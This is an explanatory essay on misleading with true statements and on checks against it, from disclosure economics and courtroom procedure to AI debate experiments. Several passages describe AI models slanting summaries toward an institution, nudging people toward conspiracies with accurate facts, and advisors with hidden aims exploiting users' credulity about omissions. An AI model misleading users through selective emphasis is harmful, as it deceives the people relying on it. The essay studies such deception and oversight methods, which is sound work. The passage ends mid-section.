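# Opposing Advocates and Competing Advisors as Checks on One-Sided Truthful Argument

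## How an advisor can mislead with true statements

People making decisions often depend on someone who knows more than they do, as a patient depends on a surgeon, a jury on the lawyers, a minister on officials, and a growing number of people on AI models. Such an advisor can lead them to a wrong conclusion without lying. Most questions have considerations on both sides, and an advisor who mentions only those on one side can bring a careful listener to a view that the evidence as a whole does not support. In a one-sided truthful argument, the speaker makes only true statements, chooses them because they favor one conclusion, and omits the considerations against it.

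The usual remedy is to let somebody else speak. Courts hear both parties, companies appoint critics to attack their own plans, and patients ask for a second opinion. Since 2018 AI researchers have also studied whether two models arguing against each other can help a person supervise systems that know more than the person does. In all these settings, the judge is whoever decides after hearing the arguments, which may be a court, a jury, a manager, a user or another AI model. An advocate is a speaker who argues for one conclusion, either by assignment or because it wants that outcome. A defense lawyer who privately doubts the client is an advocate, and so is a car dealer who needs the commission.

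### Paltering and lying

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of persuasion by language models, gives the standard definition of a liar as someone who states something he does not believe and intends someone else to believe it. Someone who makes a one-sided truthful argument may not be lying by this definition, because he may believe every sentence of it. Such an argument is closer to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

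*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from lying by commission and lying by omission, and illustrates all three with one example. A recruiter has reviewed more than 100 applications, interviewed ten people and found only one of them, Claire, fit for the job. While negotiating her offer, the recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten interviewees had the strongest credentials. This is paltering, because both statements are true but lead Claire to believe that several good candidates could take her place. The recruiter would be lying by commission if he claimed to have three other people he would happily hire. He would be lying by omission, which here means leaving a mistaken belief uncorrected, if Claire remarked that he must have plenty of qualified candidates and he said nothing.

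People seem more comfortable paltering than lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 online participants to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year, to a buyer who asks whether it has ever had problems. One group could either admit the breakdowns or claim that the car had never had any. The other group could either admit them or palter: the car drives very smoothly, and last week it started without trouble at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Honesty gave a 30 percent chance of a sale and a one-dollar bonus, the lie 80 percent, and the palter 60 percent. Although the palter was less likely to succeed than the lie, 71 percent of the second group paltered, while 55 percent of the first group lied. Participants also rated the palter as far more ethical (4.05 against 2.12 on a seven-point scale). The difference between the groups is more informative than the percentages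 themselves, which are a poor guide to real sellers because the buyer was imaginary and only a dollar was at stake. There are questions about data in other papers by one of the authors, Francesca Gino, so it matters who collected the data here. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who collected what, three of her four co-authors state that she took no part in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know.

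Paltering and one-sided truthful argument overlap but are not the same. A palter can be a single sentence that misleads through the tense of a verb, as when President Clinton told an interviewer in 1998 that there "is" no improper relationship, some months after the relationship had ended. And a one-sided truthful argument can leave a true impression, as when a prosecutor presents only the incriminating evidence against a man who is in fact guilty. It is also unclear when selection becomes wrongful. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case in which there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. A rule against selective argument would therefore be hard to write, which is one reason to look for a remedy in what else the judge hears.

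### Ten facts about two options

A small calculation shows how much damage selection can do. It needs one tool, the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a fact favors one hypothesis over another:

likelihood ratio = (chance of seeing the fact if A is better) ÷ (chance of seeing it if B is better)

Suppose a manager must choose between two suppliers, A and B, and learns that A delivered its last order on time. The manager would expect to see this 80 percent of the time if A is the better supplier and 40 percent of the time if B is. The fact is twice as likely if A is better, so its likelihood ratio is 2 in favor of A, and the manager multiplies the odds that A is better by 2. A fact with a ratio of 2 in favor of B would halve those odds. The manager can repeat this for each fact in a list if, once it is known which supplier is better, learning one fact does not change the chance of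 seeing another. Facts that meet this condition are called independent.

Now suppose there are ten independent facts, six favoring A and four favoring B, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The manager's prior odds are 1 to 1. The six A facts multiply the odds on A by 2⁶, or 64, and the four B facts divide them by 2⁴, or 16. All ten together give odds of 4 to 1 on A, a probability of 80 percent.

| What the judge hears | Odds on A | Probability that A is better |
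|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The four B facts | 1 to 16 | about 6% |
| The six A facts | 64 to 1 | about 98% |
| All ten facts | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If an advocate for B recites only the four facts that favor B, the judge will give A one chance in 17. Her arithmetic is correct and everything she heard is true, yet she is now very confident in a view that the full evidence contradicts. She treated the four facts as though they had reached her by chance, and she inferred nothing from the advocate's silence about the rest of the evidence.

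In this example, A is the true side, meaning the side whose conclusion is correct or, where no answer key exists, the side that all the available evidence best supports. The second half of the definition is needed because B will turn out to be better one time in five, even when the judge has all ten facts. The table also shows that an advocate for the true side misleads too. Someone who hears only the six A facts picks the right supplier but is 98 percent sure when she should be 80 percent sure, and may skip a precaution, such as a trial order, that the real odds would justify.

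If an opponent follows the advocate for B and adds the other six facts, the judge returns to 80 percent. The opponent doesn't refute any of the four B facts, since they are all true. But this result depends on the generous assumptions that the opponent knows the six facts and wants to present them, that the judge can take them in and check them, and that she gives each one its proper weight whichever speaker tells the better story.

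### Why checking each sentence does not catch it

A fact-checker who goes through the case for B will correctly mark all four statements as true. The error lies in the gap between 6 percent and 80 percent, which none of the statements contains. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to use only accurate information could still nudge people toward conspiracy theories, and the paper raises this difficulty for both human fact-checkers and automated monitors of AI deception. To notice the omission, the checker has to know about the six missing facts, which means carrying out the inquiry that the judge had hoped to leave to the advisor.

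Someone with the full list of facts can check which ones the advisor left out, but the advisor can still mislead through order and wording. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 language models 160 scenarios, each with six facts stipulated to be true, three supporting an institution's goal and three against it. Each model summarized the same facts twice, once under neutral instructions and once in a role such as an enrollment specialist whose program wanted more families to join an insurance plan. Neither set of instructions asked for a slanted summary.

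The models omitted very little. Unfavorable facts appeared 99.6 percent of the time in the neutral summaries and 98.5 percent of the time in those written for the institution. But when writing for the institution, all 12 models tended to put favorable facts earlier, significantly so in 11, and all 12 shifted their wording toward the institution's goal. In the insurance case, a summary that would have passed a check for missing facts described the family's yearly maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900" and called a rule that excluded out-of-network care except in emergencies an "emergency safety net".

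Because another language model scored the wording, Giannouris and colleagues also tested whether people saw the slant. Two annotators who had all six facts compared 50 pairs of summaries. In 56 percent of their judgments on the pairs with the highest distortion scores, they said the institution's version created a more favorable impression than the evidence warranted. For the lowest-scoring pairs, the figure was 14 percent, so the scores loosely track a slant that people can see. The experiment is less reassuring about omission than it looks, because six short facts fit easily in a summary. An advisor who knows 300 relevant facts must leave most of them out, and JANUS does not test which ones a model would keep.

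### An AI advisor with aims of its own

An AI model that never states a falsehood could still mislead its user. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes ordinary cases in which a model summarizes a résumé, evaluates a product listing or explains a legal clause after seeing information that its user has not seen. The model's aims can differ from the user's, as when a seller wants a purchase or a recommender favors engagement. The paper's benchmark studies messages that the receiver cannot verify. One-sided truthful argument is a related problem in which every message would pass verification.

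Three conditions together make the problem hard. The model has more information than the user, so the user cannot list what an answer leaves out. The model also has an aim other than informing the user, which either came from its operator or arose in training. Finally, the model has to select what to mention because no useful answer can contain everything, so forbidding selection is not a solution.

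Some developers' rules distinguish lying from misleading with true statements. Under the honesty principles written for Anthropic's model Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, the model should be "truthful", sincerely asserting only what it believes, and also "non-deceptive", which rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. An outsider can test the first requirement by sampling assertions and looking them up, but to test the second they must know what the model left out and what the user came to believe. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' disregard for truth, also treats paltering as a separate category of model output, alongside empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims.

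That study's definition of paltering requires an intention to mislead, and, as Jones and Bergen explain, researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions. But in the ten-fact example, a judge who hears only the four B facts ends up at 6 percent whether the advisor schemed, followed an operator's instruction or picked up a habit from its training data.

### Three remedies, and what it means for one to work

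The most familiar remedy is an advocate for the other side. It comes from the common-law courtroom, where each party presents its own evidence and attacks the other's. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied the idea to AI in 2018 and called it debate. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, before a judge who knows less than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version, in which two copies of one model each defended an assigned statement for three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge then chose between the statements.

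A second remedy is to appoint a critic who must argue against a proposal, whatever he or she believes. People call such a critic a devil's advocate, after the Catholic Church office that Pope Sixtus V established in 1587 to raise objections to candidates for sainthood. The remaining remedy is to consult several independent advisors without assigning any of them a side. Its classic justification is the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785, which shows that if voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

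Experimenters usually measure such a remedy by the judge's accuracy, the share of questions on which she picks the true side. The natural comparisons are her accuracy when she decides unaided, when she hears a single advocate, and when she receives the results of a neutral inquiry, in which someone with no stake in the outcome gathers the evidence and reports all of it.

Whether an opponent helps can depend on the comparison, as a variation on the ten facts shows. Suppose the opponent finds only three of the six A facts. The judge then hears three facts for A and four for B, which makes the odds 8 to 16 and leaves A at 33 percent. That is much better than the 6 percent A would get if she heard only the advocate for B. But she is worse off than if she had decided unaided, because she was evenly torn and now chooses the wrong supplier. A neutral inquiry would have put A at 80 percent.

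AI researchers call the single-advocate comparison consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. The measured benefit of debate depends on whether it is compared with consultancy or with the judges' unaided accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, human judges went from 63.2 percent accuracy before a debate to 70.1 percent after it, while judges who heard a consultant slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Debate's advantage was therefore about 7 points over unaided judgment and about 10 over consultancy. Carro and colleagues found the reverse, a larger advantage over unaided judgment than over consultancy. Their human judges rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate, a gain of 16 points, but finished only 9 points above the consultancy group, which had started higher and fell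 from about 51 percent to about 49. These figures don't show how the judges would have done with a neutral summary of the evidence.

Consultancy is also a weaker baseline for debate than it may appear. Experimenters usually have the consultant argue for the correct answer in half the cases, so a judge who always trusts it will score 50 percent. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recount an earlier finding that judges agree more often with stronger consultants and so become less accurate as the consultant improves. Debate's advantage over consultancy can therefore grow even if debate itself has not improved.

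Most advisors people would consult are right more than half the time. Some researchers therefore use open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues tested something close to this with 192 participants, difficult questions and a model that answered 75 percent of them correctly. All participants could converse with the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading those arguments gave no overall advantage, but it did raise accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. This could fairly count as a success if the goal is to guard against occasional bad advice from a generally reliable system, but not if the goal is to get the most decisions right.

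## When opposed interests bring out the facts

A judge can sometimes get everything she needs from a single biased advocate. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981. It depends on verifiable evidence, such as an audited account rather than a salesman's assurance that a machine is excellent. An advocate can withhold verifiable evidence but cannot fake it, because the judge can check it once she sees it.

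### How a skeptical judge breaks a silence

Suppose an independent laboratory has graded a seller's machine from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely. The seller can show the buyer the certificate stating the grade or withhold it, but he can't alter it. The buyer knows the certificate exists, and the higher she believes the grade to be, the more she will pay.

If she read nothing into silence, she would value a machine without a certificate at the average grade, 3. A seller with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by showing his certificate. Once those sellers do, the silent ones have grades of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a seller with a 3 gains by showing his too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so a seller with a 2 also gains by showing his. Only the 1s remain, and the buyer can safely treat silence as a 1. Economists call this unraveling. Sellers with poor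 grades disclose them because the buyer would otherwise assume something worse.

The same reasoning protects the manager who heard only the four facts for supplier B and gave supplier A a probability of 6 percent. Suppose she knows that there are ten facts, that each has a likelihood ratio of 2, and that the advocate for B has all of them. She can then count every fact he withholds as a fact for A. Hearing four B facts, she infers six A facts, so her odds on A are 64 to 16, or 80 percent, the same probability she would have reached with the full evidence. The advocate can't do better by withholding more. If he showed only three B facts, she would infer seven for A and put the odds on A at 16 to 1.

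### What the judge has to know

Perez-Richet (2012), in *Competing with Equivocal Information*, notes that this argument requires the judge to reason strategically, know the advocate's interests, and know what type of information he has. The manager met all three conditions by assumption. The next table shows what she concludes if she hears the same four B facts but is wrong about how many facts there are.

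| Facts the judge believes exist | Facts she infers for A | Odds on A | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 to 16 | about 6% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 14 | 10 | 64 to 1 | about 98% |

General suspicion is therefore not enough. The judge in the last row is suspicious but overcorrects, because she assumes the advocate is hiding four facts that don't exist. Mistaking which side he favors would be worse. If she believed he was arguing for A, she would take his silence to mean that none of the six missing facts favored A, count them all for B, and put the odds on A at 1 to 1,024.

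The advocate may also be silent because he has nothing more to tell. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates this with Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general. The listener is unsure of the facts and also unsure whether the witness knows them, so unraveling no longer works. In the certificate example, suppose half of all machines were never graded, and the buyer can't tell which. Sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 still show their certificates. But most of the silent sellers now have ungraded machines, whose average quality is 3, and the average over all the silent sellers is about 2.6. A seller with a 1 or a 2 does better by staying silent, because even a buyer who reasons perfectly can't tell him apart from the sellers with ungraded machines.

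People who consult an AI model often don't know how many considerations it had available or which way it leans. A user who gets four considerations can't tell whether the model had ten or 300. Most omissions are innocent, so she can infer little from the absence of any particular point. *Strategic Argumentation*, a theoretical paper about persuasion without lying, describes the same difficulty with human advisors, such as a financial adviser who may be honest or may always recommend the fund that pays him a commission, and a doctor whose patient does not know which factors she should consider. In the paper's model, as Perez-Richet summarizes it, the listener can verify every argument she hears but cannot know whether she has heard them all, and the unraveling argument fails.

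### How people read silence

People often infer too little from silence, even when they are in a position to interpret it. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple disclosure game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and how much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to act. Their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information.

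The senders' expectations were accurate, which suggests that they were exploiting a real weakness and explains why the process stops halfway. Suppose the buyer of the graded machine assumes that a silent seller's machine is a 2.5. Sellers with a 3 or better show their certificates, and those with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet. She overvalues every silent seller's machine, since those machines average 1.5, and no seller has a reason to correct her.

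Jin and colleagues found this credulity when people did not get repeated feedback. A shopper who buys the same kind of product every week may learn what silence means, but a juror rarely finds out whether the verdict was right, and a patient doesn't see how the other treatment would have gone. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers interpret silence. This could correct the buyer who takes silence to mean 2.5, but it would help less if a buyer has no idea what the seller could have shown her.

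### What an opponent adds

An opponent can make this knowledge unnecessary for the judge. Suppose a rival of the seller also has a copy of the certificate and wants the buyer to think as little of the machine as possible. Whatever grade the buyer assumes when both stay silent, the seller will reveal any higher grade and the rival will reveal any lower one. If she naively assumes a 3, the seller reveals the 4s and 5s and the rival reveals the 1s and 2s. Only a 3 goes unrevealed, so her assumption is correct, even though she has drawn no inference from anyone's silence and may not even know that the certificate exists.

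In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that whether it does depends on both the judge and the parties.

Competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. The manager who knows that there are ten facts, for example, gets to 80 percent with one advocate. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. Two advocates who both earn a commission from supplier B would recite the same four facts, and a trusting manager would stay at 6 percent no matter how many more such advocates she heard.

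If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition leads even an unsophisticated judge to the conclusion that the full evidence supports. Suppose the manager takes every fact at face value, each supplier has an advocate, and both advocates know all ten facts, which together support odds of 4 to 1 on A. If her odds are lower than that, the advocate for A has an unused fact that would raise them, and if they are higher, the advocate for B has one that would lower them. Her odds can therefore settle only at 4 to 1. She doesn't need a list of the facts or a theory of the advocates' motives to reach them.

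Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also reduce how much knowledge and sophistication the judge needs when she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. An arbitrator dividing an inheritance is in roughly this position if she wants the division that is best for the heirs as a group. Any worse division gives at least one heir less than the best one would, so that heir has a reason to produce the evidence against it.

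Milgrom and Roberts concluded that in other settings the judge needs both competition and a sophisticated skepticism. A situation from Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) suggests how the two can work together. A furnace salesman displays a chart on which one model has a low life-cycle cost, including purchase price and fuel. A customer who has never owned such a furnace may not realize that models also differ in noise, so she infers nothing when he doesn't mention it. If a rival salesman says that his furnace is quiet, she learns to ask about noise. She still needs the skepticism to draw an unfavorable conclusion when the first salesman has no noise figures to show her.

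*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) attributes to Milgrom and Roberts the condition that, whatever the truth is, at least one speaker must want it known. If this holds, full revelation is the only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices that no speaker would want to change alone. For separate pieces of evidence, the condition requires that every relevant fact be held by someone who gains by showing it. Two advocates arguing for opposite conclusions meet this condition when each fact helps one of them. They may not meet it if a fact embarrasses both sides, even though they want opposite verdicts.

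### When advocates decide what to find out

In the cases discussed so far, the evidence already exists and the advocates only decide whether to show it. In many disputes they also decide what evidence to create, by ordering a test or a clinical trial, so an advocate can mislead even while reporting every result.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially believe there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of his investigation, but he chooses which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to run.

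His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. After an incriminating report, the judge therefore puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50 percent, which is just enough to convict, assuming she convicts when evenly divided. She convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty. Her verdicts are right 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

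A defense lawyer who can order tests can change this outcome. Half of the people whom the prosecutor's report incriminates are innocent, and the judge will convict all of them unless she hears more. A decisive second test would clear the innocent half, so the defense gains by ordering one. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove more generally that when there are two possible truths, such as guilt and innocence, and the parties' interests are exactly opposed, the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium, provided the parties care at all about what she ends up believing. Whenever she is left uncertain, one party does better than it would if she knew the truth and the other does worse. The party doing worse can then produce evidence that reduces the other's advantage.

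In this proof, the parties can choose from a wide range of experiments, including one that settles the matter, but few defense lawyers can order a test that establishes innocence. Ravindran and Cui note that when the parties can run only a very limited set of experiments, competition can reduce what the judge learns, even if the parties' interests are exactly opposed.

Gentzkow and Kamenica show how competition can suppress information altogether. In their example, two drug companies each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for any given consumer. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if they think it has more than a 50 percent chance of working well for them. Each company can reveal how well its drug works for each consumer, or reveal nothing.

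If neither company reveals anything, they split the consumers who always buy, and each sells to 25 percent of the market. If only one reveals, it sells to the 20 percent for whom its drug works well, while its rival sells to half of those for whom it doesn't, or 40 percent of the market. If both reveal, each sells to 34 percent. Each company therefore sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, and consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximize their joint sales, they would reveal everything.

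The outcome changes if each company can also test the other's drug. Each then wants to expose its rival's failures, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize this contrast with a condition they call Blackwell-connectedness. It holds if, whatever the others do, each party alone could bring about any more informative outcome that all the parties could produce together. Under this condition, competition never leaves the judge with less information than collusion would, whatever the parties want. Without it, competition can leave the judge with less information than collusion if the parties have certain preferences.

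An opponent is therefore most useful when it can investigate the other side's case as well as its own. Job applicants usually can't, and in Perez-Richet's model each candidate also can't predict how the employer will react to his information. If the employer loses as much from a bad hire as she gains from a good one, and reading a file takes her almost no effort, a lone candidate with a 70 percent chance of being a good fit is certain to get the job if he says nothing. If he lets her read his file, he gets it only 70 percent of the time. The employer can't treat his silence as a sign that he is a bad fit, because he doesn't know what she would see in the file either.

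Suppose the candidate now faces a rival who has a 40 percent chance of being suitable. The employer would never hire the rival unseen, so he has to open his file, and she will read it before she hires anyone on trust. If the stronger candidate keeps his own file closed, he gets the job only when the rival proves unsuitable, which happens 60 percent of the time. If he opens it, she reads it first and his chance is 70 percent, so he opens it. But if the rival's chance of being suitable is 60 percent, she would hire the rival unseen if the first candidate disappointed her, and the first candidate prefers to keep his file closed. Perez-Richet shows that, in general, competition restores full disclosure only if some candidates are so weak that they must disclose to be hired. The exception is a large field in which the candidates don't know one another's strength, where disclosure in the symmetric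 equilibria becomes nearly complete as the number of candidates grows.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's guarantee also leaves out several features of real disputes. In their model, producing information is free and the parties act simultaneously. If they took turns, each might withhold a useful fact for fear that the other would reveal something worse in response. The judge in the model also processes everything effortlessly, so no party can drown out the others with useless messages.

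### Advice the judge cannot check

Much expert advice cannot be verified. An engineer estimates what a bridge will cost, and the official who decides cannot check the figure. Economists call such claims cheap talk, and the standard model of it comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982). In their model, an advisor knows a number between 0 and 1. The judge wants to choose that number, but the advisor wants her to choose one higher by a fixed amount, called his bias.

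An advisor with a bias of 0.12 would add 0.12 to every figure if the judge took his figures at face value, so she can't. In equilibrium, he can credibly tell her at most whether the number is below or above 0.26. She responds with the middle of the range he reports, 0.13 or 0.63. If the number is exactly 0.26, he would like her to choose 0.38, which is halfway between these two responses, so he is indifferent. He prefers to say "low" if the number is lower than that and "high" if it is higher. *Truthful AI Advisors* calculates that with a bias of only 0.01, the advisor could credibly distinguish seven ranges.

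Vijay Krishna and John Morgan added a second expert to this model in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). Both experts know the number and speak one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, the judge never benefits from consulting both. Roughly, an expert who wants a higher figure has little reason to contradict another who has pushed it up. If their biases are opposed, the judge always benefits from hearing both. She still doesn't learn everything from a single round, but she could if the experts can also rebut each other. Opposed interests therefore help even without verifiable evidence, although less than they do with it.

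In Krishna and Morgan's model, the judge knows each expert's bias. Thordal-Le Quement models a judge who does not know the experts' biases and pays to consult them one after another. Some experts are unbiased, and others want to push her decision as high as possible. The biased experts imitate the unbiased ones to discourage her from seeking further opinions. She can therefore end up worse off when more experts are available, when a larger share of them are trustworthy, or when consulting them becomes cheaper. In 2016, William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon ran a related laboratory experiment with two competing senders whose preferences the receiver did not know. The senders exaggerated more as the experiment went on, and communication deteriorated.

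People don't always play these games as selfishly as the basic theory assumes. In laboratory versions of Crawford and Sobel's game, senders often reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. *Trust me* (2022), which compares a market with one seller to a market with two, includes two motives that could restrain a seller, an aversion to misrepresenting his product and guilt about misleading the buyer. A seller who misleads the buyer with true statements would still feel the guilt, even though he hasn't lied. Competing sellers may therefore disclose honestly partly because of scruples, and not only because they are rivals.

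*Truthful AI Advisors* put eight language models in the advisor's role. Each model received the number, its bias and the payoff rule, and then sent one message. The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. On a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing about the number) to 1 (it reveals the number fully), seven of the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. The analysis excluded the eighth model because it broke the required format too often. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias, rather than a vague range. Telling them to maximize their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

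Four of the models, those built for extended reasoning, could produce the strategic answer when told how many ranges the equilibrium had, stating a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. But the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. The "judge" was a statistical procedure fitted to hundreds of past messages paired with the true numbers. It had learned to subtract the bias, so exaggerating didn't help the models and being vague would have increased their loss. The paper acknowledges that the results don't show what these models would do where being vague is to their advantage.

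An ordinary user has no such record of past messages. If the true number is 0.20 and the model gives 0.32, a trusting user chooses 0.32, the number the model's bias favors. A second model with an equal bias in the opposite direction and the same way of answering would give 0.08. The user would see that the two disagree, but the midpoint is correct only because the biases happen to be equal.

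## Trials run by the parties and trials run by the judge

Advocates can only present evidence that somebody has found. Finding it usually takes time and money for interviews, tests and searches of old files, which may yield nothing. Legal systems assign this work in two ways. In an adversarial procedure, the opposing parties find and present the evidence, and a neutral judge decides. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge or another official finds and examines the evidence.

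*Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) describes both kinds of criminal trial. In a Continental trial, the judge reads a file that summarizes what the witnesses know, asks each witness to tell the story in his own words, and then questions him. The parties ask their questions last and are not supposed to prepare the witness beforehand. In an Anglo-American trial, each party calls its own witnesses, often after rehearsing their testimony with them, and the other party cross-examines them.

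"Inquisitorial" is a crude label for real Continental courts. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) argue that the actual differences between the American and Continental systems lie in what the parties do before trial, how they obtain evidence from each other, how involved the judge is, and how witnesses testify. The economic models and most of the experiments compare idealized versions of the two procedures.

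### Why a lone investigator may stop halfway

Paying two partisans to investigate opposing sides can be cheaper than paying one impartial person to investigate both. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) showed why in *Advocates*, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the argument simply in *Sequential Advocacy*.

Suppose a hospital board must decide whether to expand a clinic, close it or leave it alone. There may be evidence of unmet demand, which favors expansion, and evidence of poor results, which favors closure. If the board receives only one kind of evidence, it does what that evidence favors. If it receives both or neither, it leaves the clinic alone. Searching for one kind of evidence costs an investigator $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40 percent of the time. The board cannot verify the effort or base a contract on the evidence, so it can only tie the investigator's pay to its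 own decision.

If one investigator does both searches, the board can offer him a bonus for any decision to expand or close. It gains nothing by also paying him when the clinic stays as it is, since he could earn that money without searching. With one search, he has a 40 percent chance of the bonus. With two, his chance is only 48 percent, because evidence for expanding and evidence for closing cancel out if he finds both. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so he will do it only if the bonus is at least $12,500. The board then pays $6,000 on average for $2,000 worth of effort. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would add nothing, and no bonus would persuade him to do it.

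Now suppose the board hires two advocates. One looks only for unmet demand and gets a bonus only if the clinic expands, and the other looks only for poor results and gets a bonus only if it closes. Each advocate wins if he finds his evidence and his opponent doesn't, which happens 24 percent of the time. A bonus of about $4,167 is enough to make each of them search. Together they cost the board $2,000 on average, a third of what the lone investigator costs.

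The investigators in this version cannot hide what they find. If the lone investigator could, he would be tempted to hide one finding whenever he had evidence for both sides. The paper *Partisan Advocates* extends the model and finds that people who already favor an outcome cost less to hire than impartial people. But the argument applies best to investigators who work only for the bonus. Many judges and officials draw a fixed salary and may investigate both sides out of professional duty.

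Beniers and colleagues also found a problem with using two advocates when the search takes time. If evidence of unmet demand turns up in the first month, the advocate for closure can at best keep the clinic as it is, which earns her nothing, so she stops looking. The board can keep her working by rewarding that outcome too, but then she may collect the money without having searched. A cheaper solution is for the advocates to take turns, as when spending ministries make the case for their budgets before the finance ministry looks for cuts. The second advocate's bonus can then depend on what the first one found. But the decision takes longer, or each side gets less time to search.

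### When the arbitrator could investigate just as well

Dewatripont and Tirole's argument concerns the cost of the search, while Shin's (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, concerns what the arbitrator learns. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties.

For example, a homeowner might blame a roofer for a leak, with each equally likely to be in the right. A roofer who is in the right can prove it 80 percent of the time, and a homeowner who is in the right can prove it 40 percent. An arbitrator who investigated alone would find proof in 60 of 100 disputes, the average of the two rates, and guess correctly in half of the other 40, for a total of 80 correct decisions.

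If the parties present the evidence instead, the roofer proves his case in 40 of the 50 disputes in which he is right, and the homeowner does so in 20 of the other 50. In the remaining 40 disputes, the homeowner is right in 30 and the roofer in only 10, because a roofer who was right could usually have proved it. The arbitrator can therefore rule for the homeowner whenever neither side proves its case, and she gets 90 of the 100 decisions right.

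Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns to a party's information, which the example also shows. With the homeowner's chance fixed at 40 percent, raising the roofer's from 20 to 40 percent does not improve the arbitrator's accuracy, but raising it from 40 to 60 adds 10 points. The returns do not increase when she investigates herself, because every 20 points of extra information add 10 points of accuracy. In the example, the advantage disappears if the parties are equally well informed. It also disappears if she does not know which party should have had proof, or does not hold that party's silence against him, because she is then guessing in 40 disputes again.

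Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither procedure is always better. They weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal investigating judge. In their model, the adversarial judge relies on the most favorable evidence that each party produces, while the inquisitorial judge averages a sample. Suppose five appraisers estimate the damage to a house at $40,000, $50,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $100,000. A judge who hears only the highest and lowest figures and splits the difference awards $70,000, while the average of all five is $60,000. A single odd appraisal can distort her award more, but the parties may know of better appraisers than she could find herself.

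Parties can also embellish their evidence, but in Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, doing so is costly. In the model's equilibrium, the two parties never both testify. If the evidence strongly favors one party, that party testifies, and if it is close to what the arbitrator already expected, neither does. She may therefore hear from only one side even when the procedure is open to both. Under the inquisitorial procedure, she decides how much testimony to hear. A later version of the paper gives conditions under which one procedure is better than the other.

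An opponent can also make an advocate search less. Navin Kartik, Frances Xu Lee and Wing Suen show this for biased experts who pay to acquire information and can conceal it. In the roofing example, the homeowner's silence alone raises the probability that the roofer is right from 50 to about 63 percent, before the arbitrator infers anything from the roofer's own silence. The roofer therefore has less to gain from paying for an inspection than he would if nobody were investigating him.

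### How hard partisans search

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested whether partisan lawyers search harder. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a case about a man who had stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down in a tavern. The only issue was whether he had acted in lawful self-defense. The students had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter with points, and each additional fact took more points than the last. They then chose which facts to send to the judge, and the experiment ended without a verdict.

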